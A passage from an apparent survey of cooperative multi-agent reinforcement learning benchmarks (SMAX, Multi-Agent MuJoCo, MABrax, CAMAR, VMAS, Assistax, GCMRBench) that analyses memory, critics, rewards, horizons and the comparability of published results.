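| Action coupling | 4 | 0 |
| Directed information | 6 | 2 |

Memory helped on all 12 maps but on only 4 of the other 25 scenarios in the audit, which is the best argument for the suite. The size of the effect varies a lot, though. On a scale where a perfect battle earns a return of 2, the median gain was 1.24 on 2s3z and 0.17 on 6h_vs_8z. On the SMACv2-style maps it was 0.46 with five units, 0.40 with ten and 0.21 with twenty.

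The pattern also differs from an older result. Samvelyan and colleagues removed the recurrent layer from QMIX's agents in SMAC and found that memory was unnecessary on 3s5z but crucial on 3s_vs_5z, where agents need it to kite. In SMAX, memory added 1.17 on 3s5z and only 0.23 on 3s_vs_5z. The two experiments used different learners, and SMAX also changes the game by using the real unit ranges and having each enemy chase whatever it can see. A SMAX map with a SMAC name is therefore a different task, and results on one shouldn't be read as results on the other.

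Some of the benefit may also come from counting steps, since on several SMAC maps the step count was almost all a policy needed. Giving the feed-forward policy the time step as an extra input would separate the effect of counting from the effect of remembering hidden enemies.

Private information flow appeared on two thirds of both the old and the new maps. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the redesign may not have widened this gap as intended. That is possible, but the evidence is weak. With only three new maps, a different result on one would change the share to a third or to all. The estimator is also biased upward. Most importantly, the three maps follow the standard SMACv2 design, without the extended challenge that Ellis and colleagues added to make private information matter.

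### Why researchers still use it

SMACv2's redesign did not change the two properties that matter most here. Agents still choose from a list of moves and targets, and fight short battles in which they receive rewards for damage as it happens.

The suite's defenders can still argue that it needs little compute, has published results to compare against and requires agents to use memory. SMAX has strengthened the first argument by removing the game engine. The published results are harder to compare against than they seem. In WhiRL's *SMAC*, the official code repository, the maintainers warn that performance is not always comparable between versions of StarCraft II. Yu and colleagues also edited SMAC itself to change the observations and state, and Ellis and colleagues chose not to adopt those changes. Comparing a new score with an old one is therefore safe only if the game version, inputs and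 training budget all match.

By 2022, both value-based and policy-gradient methods did well on every map in the original SMAC, leaving little room for improvement. SMACv2 left far more room, with win rates near 50% on maps with equal team sizes and very low on maps with unequal ones. These win rates are probably not the highest achievable, because MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped.

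New papers still use the SMAC family, mostly through SMAX. *Oryx* (2025), which describes a method for learning from recorded data, calls SMAX a widely adopted benchmark and tests on SMACv2-style maps with 5 to 30 units. *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses SMAX, and notes that SMAX's reward gives half of the return for damage and half for winning, which fixes the imbalance on maps like 27m_vs_30m. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (November 2026) tests on four SMAX maps, three with the fixed armies of the 2019 suite. Researchers who also want to cover continuous control have to add a second suite, as Lee and colleagues did when they tested MAC-Flow on both SMAC and Multi-Agent MuJoCo.

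## Multi-Agent MuJoCo and MABrax: continuous joints and dense rewards

Researchers who need continuous actions usually choose Multi-Agent MuJoCo. Peng and colleagues built it in 2020 alongside FACMAC, because few benchmarks with continuous actions were varied, fully cooperative and partially observable at once. They took single robots from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of tasks that run in the physics engine MuJoCo, and divided each robot's joints among several agents. MABrax rebuilds some of these tasks in Brax, a simulator that runs on graphics processors. Both suites require real motor control over long episodes, but little planning ahead.

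### One ant, two agents

Ant is a four-legged robot with eight motors, one at the hip and one at the ankle of each leg. Each motor takes a torque between −1 and 1. In the 2x4 split, two agents control four motors each. In the maintained version of the suite, documented in Farama Foundation's *Ant*, one agent controls the front legs and the other controls the back legs. The 2x4d split gives each agent two diagonally opposite legs, and the 4x2 split gives each leg its own agent.

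Peng and colleagues treat the robot as a graph, with joints as points and body segments as the links between them. Each agent always sees its own joints, and a parameter $k$ sets how many links beyond them it can see. All four hips attach to the torso, so the back hips are one link away from the front legs, and the back ankles are two links away.

| Setting | What the front-leg agent sees of the back legs |
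| --- | --- |
| $k = 0$ | nothing |
| $k = 1$ | the positions of both hips |
| $k = 2$ | the positions of both hips and both ankles |

The maintained version uses $k = 1$ by default. According to the Farama Foundation page, each agent also observes the velocities of its own joints and the torso's position and velocity. Little remains hidden, since an agent can infer much of what the other pair of legs has just done from the torso's motion. At $k = 2$, the only joint readings an agent lacks are the velocities of the other agent's legs.

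Peng and colleagues give practical reasons for dividing one robot among several agents. Signals inside a robot can arrive late or fail, and a leg that can act on local information keeps working when they do. The division also allows comparison with single-agent results and separates coordination from the problem of exploring a space with several robots. That separation is a drawback in a long-horizon benchmark, because much of the difficulty in many long tasks is finding out where to go.

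A few tasks in the suite are less typical. In Reacher, which has a two-jointed arm, only one of the two agents sees the target, but its partner needs that information too. Another task joins two running robots with an elastic tendon. The suite also has a swimmer and an ant that can be made from any number of segments.

### Paid at every step

All the agents receive the reward of the original single-robot task. For Ant, apart from a small term for contact forces, it is

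$$r_t = \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} + 1 - 0.5\,\lVert \mathbf{u}_t \rVert^2,$$

where $\Delta x / \Delta t$ is the forward speed, the 1 is a bonus for staying upright, and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the list of all eight torques. The locomotion tasks all follow this pattern, with different weights. MARLlib, a software library for MARL, lists the suite's reward as dense.

The bonus makes raw returns easy to misread. An ant that stands still and applies no torque receives about 1 per step, or 1,000 over a full episode, so a return of 1,000 on Ant does not show that the team can walk. Uniformly random torques incur an average effort penalty of 1.33 per step, which more than cancels the bonus. The two-agent version of Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, has no such bonus, and a motionless robot receives nothing.

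Episodes are usually limited to 1,000 steps. Peng and colleagues used this limit in their experiments, and it also appears in the example in the original code's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms' *Multi-Agent Mujoco* reproduces. Episodes with Ant and several other robots end earlier if the robot falls. Peng and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, a tenth of the limit.

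Even 100 steps is probably more than the task needs. Suppose the ant has settled into a gait that repeats every 25 steps. A full episode then contains 40 nearly identical strides. The ant's position along the track changes, but it doesn't affect the reward or the best next action. If a gait repeats every $P$ steps, its discounted return from the start of a stride is close to

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^P}\sum_{t=0}^{P-1}\gamma^t r_t.$$

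The fraction in front is the same for every gait with that period, so the gait with the highest reward over one stride also has the highest reward over the episode. The learner has to look about 25 steps ahead to find it. Making the episode ten times longer would add strides but wouldn't make the best gait any harder to find.

There are two exceptions. The robot has to accelerate from a standing start, and it has to avoid movements that look fast but lead to a fall. Both require planning more than one stride ahead, but the cause of a fall is probably a few strides back at most. The task has no sequence of stages like the box-carrying team's pinching, lifting, walking and lowering.

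A designer can test this argument by training with a discount of 0.95, which gives a horizon of 20 steps, and scoring the policies on undiscounted return. If the team runs almost as fast as one trained with a discount of 0.99, the task didn't need the longer horizon. The argument doesn't apply to versions of MABrax that give reward only for reaching a goal, which a later section covers.

### Feed-forward, recurrent and blind agents

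Tessera and colleagues (2025) compared feed-forward and recurrent IPPO policies on five MABrax robots, training for 10 million steps with 16 random seeds per robot. They tried 32 learning rates for each robot and network type, so the comparison doesn't depend on one type getting better settings. The feed-forward policies scored higher across the five robots combined.

Their explanation is that a robot's current joint angles and velocities already determine the best torque, so memory adds little. They also suggest that agents have little reason to model teammates they can barely see. The first point depends on agents observing velocities. If agents saw only joint positions, a policy would need to compare successive readings to work out how fast a leg was moving, so memory would help, but it would only need to cover a step or two.

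Tessera and colleagues tested the same robots again in their 2026 audit, using IPPO and MAPPO with ten seeds and 100 million steps. The table shows the median differences in return.

| Robot and split | Recurrent minus feed-forward | MAPPO minus IPPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, 4x2 | −1,028 | +3,488 |
| Half-Cheetah, 6x1 | −184 | +1,466 |
| Hopper, 3x1 | +160 | +607 |
| Humanoid, 9 and 8 joints | +32 | +397 |
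| Walker, 2x3 | +452 | +74 |

Memory gave a statistically significant advantage on only one of the five robots. Its results still look a little better than in the 2025 paper, with a positive median on three robots, possibly because recurrent networks learn more slowly and benefited from ten times as much training. The large loss on Ant must come from the learning process, like the recurrent policies' loss on the Overcooked layout. The two papers may also have used different versions of Ant, since the 2025 paper labels its split 2x4 and the 2026 paper 4x2.

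MAPPO, which has a centralised critic, had a higher median return than IPPO on all five robots, and on Ant the difference was more than three times the return of a motionless robot. Seeing the whole body evidently helps a critic estimate the return. MAPPO's policies use the same local observations as IPPO's, so these results don't show that the agents need to see the whole body when they act.

In the 2025 paper, Tessera and colleagues also trained blind agents, which still earned what the paper calls non-trivial returns on some of the robots. This is a stricter test than the open-loop experiments on SMAC, because the agents there were given the elapsed time.

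Three features of the tasks help to explain the result. According to the Farama Foundation, the only randomness in the underlying MuJoCo tasks is a little noise on a fixed initial state, so the robots always start in almost the same pose. A gait is rhythmic, and a recurrent network can produce a rhythm without any input. On robots with an upright bonus, a team can earn a substantial return by not falling over. Half-Cheetah has no such bonus, so a good blind score on it is more worrying than the same score on Ant.

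When a paper scales blind returns on Ant against a baseline, as described earlier, the baseline should be a motionless robot rather than one taking random actions. Random torques are penalized so heavily that almost any calm policy looks good by comparison.

### Does the shared body explain the probes?

MABrax also has some of the best results in the 2026 audit. On all five robots, teammates' information helped to predict an agent's actions, and so did teammates' past behaviour, which the audit measures with directed information. Agents' simultaneous actions were coupled on three of the five. These results seem to conflict with the weak case for memory and with the blind agents' returns.

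The obvious explanation is that the agents share a body. When the front legs push, the torso pitches and the load on the back legs changes. This accounts well for the result on directed information, which leaves out what the second agent currently observes. The push changes what the back-leg agent observes next, and that agent responds, so the front-leg agent's actions do influence the back-leg agent's. However, the back-leg agent would respond the same way if it had stepped on a bump, so it needs to react well to its own observations but doesn't need a model of its partner.

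The shared body can't explain the result on private information flow in the same way. As explained earlier, the true value of that measure is zero for any decentralised team, and so is history-action relevance for a feed-forward policy. The audit's estimates for MAPPO were nevertheless far from zero:

| Robot | History-action relevance, feed-forward | Private information flow, feed-forward | Private information flow, recurrent |
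| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Ant | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Walker | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Every number in the table should be zero. The two feed-forward columns rise and fall together, which suggests that one error in the estimator produces both.

The shared body probably makes that error larger. In a steady gait, all the legs move in one rhythm, so the position of any leg indicates the robot's place in its stride. A teammate's recent movements therefore give a slightly noisy copy of information the agent already has, and the estimator wrongly attributes part of it to the teammate. The recurrent estimates are much lower, perhaps because they use the network's hidden state instead of a window of raw observations and actions, which leaves the estimator less to subtract.

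The finding that teammates' information is predictive in all five scenarios is therefore weak evidence that MABrax agents need private information from one another. Cross-play would be a better test of how much the agents depend on each other. A designer could pair the front-leg agent from one training run with the back-leg agent from another and see whether the ant still runs. If it does, the reason may be that every run converged on the same gait.

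### One name, several tasks

Two papers can both report a score on "Ant 2x4" and have tested different problems. The original code and the maintained version differ in several ways:

| | Original code | Maintained version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underlying robot tasks | Gym, version 2 | Gymnasium, version 4 or 5 |
| Torso visible to every agent on Ant | no | yes |
| The "diagonal" split, 2x4d | not actually diagonal | diagonal |

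According to Peng and colleagues' paper, all Ant agents can observe the torso's velocity. The maintainers report that the original code omitted this observation and that they have fixed the error. Scores from the original code may therefore come from a harder task than the paper describes.

Researchers also choose the observation settings themselves. In their own experiments, Peng and colleagues set $k = 0$ and showed the agents positions without velocities, while the original code's instructions list $k = 1$ for every task. Training budgets range from 2 or 4 million steps in 2020 to 100 million in the 2026 audit. MABrax also uses a different physics engine, Brax, and a gait that exploits how one engine handles ground contact may not work in the other.

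The largest change is to let every agent see the full state. Tessera et al. (2025) warned against this practice, which they found in Wang et al. (2023) and Zhong et al. (2024). With the full state, each agent can work out the best joint action for the whole robot and carry out its own part, so the best possible team is exactly as good as the best single controller. The task can still be a useful test of learning algorithms, since training several networks at once is hard, but it no longer tests how well agents act on partial information.

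A higher score in a fully observable version is therefore not evidence of a better method. A comparison is safe only if both results use the same split, observation settings, software version, physics engine and training budget. Rerunning the older method is usually easier than confirming all of these from a paper.

The maintained version of Multi-Agent MuJoCo makes it easy to compare the team with a single controller. According to Farama Foundation's *MaMuJoCo (Multi-Agent MuJoCo)*, setting the split to "None" creates one agent that sees everything and controls every joint.

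### Why researchers still use it

The suite's main advantage is that it tests motor control directly. Each agent chooses torques for up to nine joints, and the robot falls or slows down if the torques are poorly coordinated. Given the earlier caution about on-off control, a paper that uses the suite to show the value of fine control should include a discretised baseline.

It also still distinguishes stronger methods from weaker ones, which much of the original SMAC no longer does. Besides the gaps between MAPPO and IPPO, Peng and colleagues found that a version of FACMAC that added up the agents' values did far worse than the standard version on the two-agent Humanoid and the ten-agent swimmer. These differences are useful for comparing how well methods learn to coordinate many joints, but much less so for comparing long-range planning.

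MABrax makes large experiments practical. The 2026 audit's protocol uses five robots, four combinations of algorithm and network, ten seeds and 100 million steps per run, for a total of 20 billion steps before any tuning. Peng and colleagues trained for 2 or 4 million steps per run with seven seeds. With more seeds, researchers can tell a real difference between methods from luck, which matters when a robot may never learn to walk in a bad run.

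The suite remains common in new work. In 2025, Tessera and colleagues described benchmarks of this kind as ubiquitous. In 2026, Li and colleagues used it to test online diffusion policies, and Lee and colleagues used recorded data from it to test flow policies.

Benchmark designers can also use the maintained version to divide robots in new ways or add robots from outside the suite. In one example from its documentation, one agent controls the 12 leg joints of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robot and another controls the 7 joints of its arm. The user has to supply the task. Rewarding the agents for forward speed would produce another running benchmark, while rewarding them only when they have fetched an object from another room and put it down would require them to coordinate walking and grasping over a much longer period.

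## Newer environments with continuous actions: CAMAR, VMAS and Assistax

Multi-Agent MuJoCo splits one body among several agents, whereas in newer suites each agent has its own body and has to find its way, avoid the others or handle something with them. In *CAMAR* (Continuous Actions Multi-Agent Routing; Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik, 2026), disc-shaped robots cross a flat map to separate goals. *VMAS* (Vectorized Multi-Agent Simulator; Bettini, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2022) has small team tasks such as pushing a heavy package. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) pairs a robot arm with a simulated patient, and in *GCMRBench* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) two robot arms push, lift and stack objects.

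| Suite | Action values per agent | Decisions per episode | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAMAR | 2 | 160 | every step |
| VMAS | 2 | 100 in recent experiments | depends on the task, often every step |
| Assistax | 7 for the robot, 2 or 3 for the patient | 1,000 | every step |
| GCMRBench | unpublished | unpublished | unpublished; scored by success rate |

The episode lengths for CAMAR and Assistax are inferences from their published scores, explained below.

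### How CAMAR works

Each CAMAR robot is a disc, and each wall is a row of small circles, because a graphics processor can compute the distance between two circles very quickly. A robot's action is a force with two components. When the robot overlaps a wall or another robot, the simulator pushes it away with the force

$$\mathbf{f}^{c} = f_0\, k \log\left(1 + e^{(d_{\min} - d)/k}\right)\mathbf{n},$$

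where $d$ is the distance between the two centres, $d_{\min}$ is the sum of the radii, $\mathbf{n}$ points away from the obstacle, $f_0$ sets the strength of the push and $k$ its softness. The force is zero when $d \geq d_{\min}$. The simulator adds up the pushes from all contacts and combines them with the robot's own force $\mathbf{f}^a$:

$$\mathbf{v}' = (1-\delta)\,\mathbf{v} + \frac{\mathbf{f}^a + \mathbf{f}^c}{m}\,\Delta t, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{v}'\,\Delta t.$$

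Here $m$ is the robot's mass and $\delta$ is the damping, the fraction of its velocity the robot loses at each physics step. The robot's speed has an upper limit.

CAMAR's robots barely coast. Its PyPI page lists a default damping of 0.25, so a robot has less than 6% of its speed left ten physics steps after it stops pushing. A policy has to steer well, but it doesn't have to plan its braking. An alternative motion model for wheeled robots takes a forward speed and a turning speed as its two actions. These robots can't move sideways, which should make narrow gaps harder. Designers can mix both kinds of robot in one team and vary their sizes.

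Each robot observes only the vectors to the nearest objects within a set distance and the direction of its goal. Vectors to teammates and walls have the same form, so a single observation doesn't show which objects are moving. The robots can't send each other messages.

The reward of robot $i$ has four terms:

$$r_i(t) = 0.5\,[\text{all at goals}] + 0.5\,[i \text{ at its goal}] - [i \text{ touching something}] + s\,\big(g_i(t-1) - g_i(t)\big).$$

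Each bracket is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Here $g_i$ is the straight-line distance from the robot to its goal, and $s$ is a coefficient set by the user. The distance term is spread over the episode and adds up to $s\,(g_i(0) - g_i(T))$ after $T$ steps, so its total depends only on the robot's starting and final distances from the goal. The robot also receives a reward at every step it spends at the goal, so it earns more by arriving early.

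CAMAR is not strictly a Dec-POMDP, because the only reward the robots share is the bonus for having all of them at their goals. Each robot is rewarded mostly for its own journey, so there is little credit to divide among teammates.

### Maps and generalisation tiers

CAMAR can generate random grids of obstacles, mazes of connected rooms, and caves. It can also load layouts that the user draws in text, and maps from MovingAI, an established collection for pathfinding research that includes city streets. The published experiments use 12 settings, each with 8 or 32 robots. Six are random grids with an obstacle density of 0, 5 or 15%, so two have no fixed obstacles. The other six are mazes in which the probability that extra openings connect the rooms is 0.4, 0.65 or 1.

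The evaluation protocol has three tiers:

- **Easy:** train and test on the same setting, with new starting points and goals.
- **Medium:** train on one setting and test on all 12, which changes the number of robots and the obstacles.
- **Hard:** train on any maps except MovingAI's, then test on MovingAI street maps with different team sizes.

The protocol specifies three training seeds and 1,000 test episodes per evaluation. It summarises results by the interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the scores), which is less sensitive to outlying runs.

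Pshenitsyn and colleagues ran their experiments only on random grids and mazes, so the hard tier has no published baselines. Their main results probably come from the medium tier, because the 5,184 evaluations they report equal 12 learning methods × 3 seeds × 12 training settings × 12 test settings. The number of trained models fits less well, since the same breakdown gives 432 and the paper reports 532. If the main results do come from the medium tier, most of the learned policies' scores are from settings they never trained on.

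### The main results

The success rate is the share of robots at their goals on the last step. Flowtime measures how long the robots take to arrive, and coordination is 1 minus the share of robot-steps with a collision.

| Method | Success, grids | Flowtime, grids | Coordination, grids | Success, mazes | Flowtime, mazes | Coordination, mazes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAPPO | 0.83 | 984 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1,484 | 1.00 |
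| IPPO | 0.41 | 1,695 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 2,104 | 1.00 |
| IDDPG | 0.34 | 1,851 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 2,772 | 1.00 |
| MASAC | 0.28 | 1,843 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 2,098 | 0.78 |
| ISAC | 0.12 | 2,523 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 2,808 | 1.00 |
| MADDPG | 0.04 | 2,508 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 2,745 | 0.85 |
| RRT* + MAPPO | 0.83 | 971 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1,326 | 1.00 |
| RRT* + IPPO | 0.42 | 1,426 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1,316 | 1.00 |
| RRT* + controller | 0.68 | 2,010 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1,807 | 0.97 |
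| RRT + controller | 0.41 | 2,440 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 2,049 | 0.56 |

IDDPG is a version of MADDPG in which each agent has its own critic, which receives only that agent's information. MASAC and ISAC are the centralised and independent versions of soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for varied actions. RRT and RRT* are classical planners, described below.

The results also include the makespan, the step at which the last robot arrives. It is 160 for every method on both map types, except for MAPPO (151) and MAPPO with planner information (150) on random grids. Robots that never arrive count as arriving at the step limit, so the limit is almost certainly 160.

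The paper defines flowtime as the average arrival step per robot, which could never exceed 160, yet the values run into the thousands. They make sense as sums over robots, which can reach 1,280 with 8 robots and 5,120 with 32, an average of 3,200. In a longer 2025 version of the paper, Pshenitsyn and colleagues also report an experiment with 8 robots, in which MADDPG had no success and a flowtime of 1,241 to 1,259, just under the maximum of 1,280. Dividing the flowtimes on random grids by the average team size of 20 gives a rough arrival time per robot of 49 steps for MAPPO and 100 for RRT* with a controller.

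Flowtime and success rate may not match because flowtime uses a robot's first arrival at its goal, even if the robot later leaves. In the 8-robot experiment, MASAC's success rate was 0.26. If the other 74% of robots had never reached their goals, they alone would have added about 947 to the flowtime, but the reported total is 813. Some robots must have reached their goals and then drifted or been pushed off.

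### Planners against learned policies

RRT*, an improved version of the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), grows a tree of random points through the free space until a branch reaches the goal, then keeps reconnecting the branches to shorten the route. A simple controller then steers the robot along the path. In mazes this method scored 0.69 and beat every learned policy, including MAPPO at 0.57. On random grids MAPPO did better, scoring 0.83 to the planner's 0.68.

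The planner does better than learned policies in mazes partly because it has the whole map, while a learned policy observes only nearby objects and the direction of its goal. MAPPO's success rate drops sharply from grids to mazes but the planner's hardly changes, as one would expect if the main difficulty of a maze is finding the route.

The hybrid methods partly test this explanation. At the start of an episode, RRT* samples paths between each robot and its goal, and the robot's observation includes those paths and their estimated costs. In mazes this raised IPPO's success rate from 0.21 to 0.51, so route information was a large part of what it lacked. But MAPPO did no better with the paths than without them, and neither hybrid matched the simple controller that follows a planned path directly. Pshenitsyn and colleagues suggest that the longer observation may be too much for a small network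 to handle. If the main table comes from the medium tier, unfamiliar maps would also hold back the learned policies but not the planner, which plans separately for each map.

The planner baseline ignores the other robots. Its robots also arrive late, so some of its failures may come from a slow controller running out of time. A planner that routes the whole team together would be a stronger baseline and would show how much of the remaining failure comes from congestion that no policy could avoid.

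A robot that follows the planner and ignores its teammates still reaches its goal about two thirds of the time, and on random grids it collides in only 0.3% of steps. Most of CAMAR's difficulty therefore seems to come from individual navigation, at least with up to 32 robots. One small task in the paper does depend on cooperation, because two robots must pass each other in a corridor and only the smaller one fits into the side chamber. IPPO did better there with separate networks than with a shared one, while MAPPO with separate networks failed.

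Comparisons among the learning methods need more caution because their training lengths differed. MAPPO and IPPO, which learn only from fresh experience, trained for 20 million steps, while the other four, which reuse stored experience, trained for 2 million. Researchers often give methods that reuse experience fewer steps, but a tenfold difference makes it unfair to rank the two groups against each other. In the learning curves, MAPPO passed a success rate of 0.6 only after about 3 million steps, so its lead at 2 million would have been smaller. However, the curves for ISAC, IDDPG and MASAC had flattened before training ended, which suggests that more steps alone wouldn't have improved them much.

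MADDPG's near-zero scores probably say more about this implementation than about the method. IDDPG, which differs mainly in its critic, reached 0.77 in the 8-robot experiment where MADDPG scored 0. The centralised critic in that version learns from the average of the robots' rewards, which hides who earned what. Giving each robot its own centralised critic raised MASAC from 0.26 to 0.44 but did nothing for MADDPG. (The accompanying text ranks the improved MASAC below ISAC, but the results have ISAC at 0.21.)

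The confidence intervals don't help much in judging these gaps. Most are ±0.001, which is implausibly narrow for three training seeds and probably reflects only the variation between test episodes.

### What CAMAR tests about horizon

CAMAR's episodes are about as long as a typical SMAC battle, short enough for an ordinary discount factor of 0.99 to cover. Each robot's only task is to reach its goal. On an open map, the distance term in the reward rewards a good action one step later.

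Mazes are different because the reward term uses straight-line distance. Suppose a wall stands between a robot and its goal, and the only gap is 20 steps away in the wrong direction. A robot that heads for the gap loses reward for 20 steps and needs about 20 more to get back to its original distance, so it takes roughly 40 steps to pull ahead of a robot that stopped at the wall. The reward delay is therefore about as long as the detour, which makes the mazes a moderate test of foresight. The reward arrives at every step but often rewards movement in the wrong direction, so "misleading" describes it more accurately than "sparse", the term Pshenitsyn and colleagues use.

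Retraining MAPPO with the length of the planned path in place of the straight-line distance would show how much the misleading reward matters. If MAPPO then matched the planner, its difficulty came from the reward and not from navigation.

Designers can also make CAMAR a harder test of long horizons by setting the distance coefficient $s$ to 0, so that a robot gets no positive reward until it arrives. Collisions are still penalized, though, so an untrained robot may learn to stand still, which is safe and gives a reward of exactly zero. This version would need larger maps, a higher step limit and probably a smaller collision penalty. It should also include recurrent policies, since a robot that sees only its surroundings has to remember which corridors it has already tried.

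### Point robots with a shared task: MPE and VMAS

CAMAR's physics comes from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE), the set of moving-point tasks that met every criterion in the 2026 audit by Tessera and colleagues. In simple_spread, for example, agents must spread out to cover several landmarks, and in simple_tag, a group chases a faster opponent. VMAS reimplements all nine MPE scenarios so that a graphics processor can run thousands of copies at once, and its 2022 version adds 12 new ones. VMAS agents also choose a two-component force.

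Several VMAS scenarios resemble the box carry more closely than anything in CAMAR. In Transport, agents push packages that can be too heavy for one agent to move. In Balance, they carry a ball upwards on a loose beam against gravity. In Wheel, they push a heavy bar around a pivot until it reaches a target speed, which requires some agents to push and others to slow it down.

Bettini, Kortvelesy and colleagues trained several forms of PPO on four scenarios, for 24 million steps with ten seeds each, and compared them with hand-written rules:

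| Scenario | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Transport | only IPPO learned the best behaviour |
| Wheel | no method solved it, and all did worse than the hand-written rule |
| Balance | every method solved it and beat the hand-written rule |
| Give Way | only a single central controller and IPPO with separate networks solved it |

Give Way repeats the corridor problem, except that one agent has to step aside into a gap. Two agents with a shared network tend to make the same choice, which explains why separate networks helped. Balance was easy largely because the agents observed nearly everything, so its difficulty depends on what the designer lets them observe.

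The evidence on centralised critics conflicts. In Transport, every method with a centralised component failed, which the 2022 paper attributes to the long joint input. *BenchMARL* (Bettini, Prorok and Moens, 2023) compared nine algorithms on three VMAS tasks (Navigation, Sampling and Balance), and the three with centralised critics, MAPPO, MASAC and MADDPG, did best overall. The paper attributes this to the critics' access to global information. Since MADDPG was also the worst method in CAMAR, a ranking from one suite of point robots does not reliably predict the ranking in another. The number of agents may explain some of the difference, because a critic that takes all observations as one list has a much longer input with 32 robots.

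Bettini, Prorok and Moens also found that value-based methods such as QMIX, which ran on versions of the tasks with discrete actions, did worse than the actor-critic methods. They suggest that the discrete actions might be the cause, but the learning algorithms also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this.

VMAS episodes are short in current practice. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) uses 100-step episodes to compare MAPPO with Disco103, a learning rule found by computer search on single-agent tasks. In Navigation, where two agents each have to occupy a goal at the same time, MAPPO teams succeeded in 95% of episodes after about a million training steps. MAPPO agents had the same success rate when paired with ten partners they had not trained with. Navigation is thus nearly solved, and success doesn't seem to depend on having trained with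 one's partner.

The result was very different in Wind Flocking, where two agents fly in formation and shelter each other from the wind, so each agent's position directly affects the other. Over training, MAPPO's return rose by 1.46 when agents played with their own partners but by only 0.25 with unfamiliar ones. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the pair, which team return alone would not have shown.

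The rewards in these two tasks depend on position at every step. Some other VMAS scenarios give rewards less often. In Discovery, agents receive a reward only when enough of them gather at a target, which then moves elsewhere. Even there, the 100-step episode limits how long a reward can be delayed.

### A robot and a patient: Assistax

Assistax requires much harder motor control. A robot arm with seven torque-controlled joints helps a simulated person, whose actions are either three values for the right shoulder and elbow or two for the head. The two train together for a shared reward on five tasks: scratching an itch, wiping the person's arm in bed, lifting and repositioning a weak arm, feeding, and brushing teeth. The simulation uses simple rigid shapes to keep training fast.

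The published maximum returns imply episodes of 1,000 steps. In bed bathing, the robot can earn up to 1 per step for staying close to the next point on the arm, plus 3 for each of the 52 points it wipes. Over 1,000 steps, the maximum is 1,000 + 156 = 1,156, which matches the published figure. In tooth brushing, the reward is at most about 3.14 per step, and the published maximum is 3,140.

The long episodes have little delayed reward, because nearly every task rewards closeness to a target at every step. In scratching, for example, the robot earns reward for approaching the itch and more for pressing with about 3 newtons while moving at 0.1 metres per second. This is a good test of fine force control but not of planning.

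Lifting the weak arm is the most promising exception. The robot first has to hook the patient's arm and then move it to a target near the waist. The waist reward is $10\,(1 - \tanh(d/0.1))$ per step, where $d$ is the remaining distance in metres. This reward is 2.4 at 10 centimetres, 0.05 at 30 centimetres and 0.001 at half a metre. If the arm starts far from its target, the largest reward in the task therefore gives almost no guidance until the lift is nearly finished.

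In the bed-bathing task, the robot maximises its return by waiting until the final moment to wipe the last of the 52 points, which ends the episode. Wiping that point earns 3, but hovering next to it earns almost 1 per step, which is worth more after four steps. Benchmark designers should avoid this flaw. The number of points wiped and the time taken would measure the task better than the return does.

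Hinckeldey and colleagues searched 168 hyperparameter settings for each method and task, then ran 16 seeds. Feed-forward IPPO and MAPPO were consistently among the best methods, and MASAC did well on many tasks. Recurrent versions did no better, and recurrent IPPO did worse. Memory probably adds little because the observations already include the patient's joint angles and velocities and the exact position of the target. The same pattern appeared in MABrax, probably for a similar reason.

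The more unusual part of Assistax tests ad hoc teamwork, a broader problem that includes zero-shot coordination. For each task, Hinckeldey and colleagues created 630 simulated patients who differ in their disabilities and in how much force, speed and repeated contact they like. To make the test hard, they trained a robot with the five patients who cared most about speed, then tested it with the other 625. Returns were clearly lower with the new patients, but the gap was much smaller when the robot trained with more patients or with a random selection.

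Almost all of the gap came from the part of the reward that measures the patients' preferences. Both agents receive these preferences as seven numbers in their observations, so the robot has to respond correctly to numbers outside the range it trained on, rather than work out what its partner wants. It would have to do the same with a motionless patient. The result is therefore good evidence that these policies generalise poorly to new preferences, but much weaker evidence that they struggle to coordinate.

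Freezing the patient, as in the earlier check for cooperation, would help to separate the two. The reward terms mainly concern what the robot does, and the patient helps by lifting an arm or moving its mouth towards the spoon. Lifting the weak arm seems the task most likely to need an active patient, who can share the effort.

### Two arms learning from recordings: GCMRBench

GCMRBench contains 22 tasks for two robot arms, with each arm as an agent. Eleven are cooperative, such as lifting, inserting and stacking, and four are competitive. Three are handovers or similar tasks in which one arm continues what the other started, three involve several goals, and one is a mixture. Tasks such as reaching targets in order or stacking in turns are closer to a chain of dependent subtasks than any task in CAMAR or VMAS.

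The suite is mainly for offline learning and supplies 56 datasets from trained policies, random actions and human experts. Li, Chang and colleagues measure success rates because they argue that maximising a score over a fixed number of steps is a poor measure of whether a robot can do a job. The table gives average success rates over five runs on three tasks. MABC imitates the recorded actions, while OMIGA and InSPO are offline learning methods designed to improve on them.

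| Task | Data | MABC | OMIGA | InSPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lift | good | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Lift | medium | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Insert, with changing goals | good | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Insert, with changing goals | medium | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Stack in turns | human experts | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Stack in turns | mixed | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

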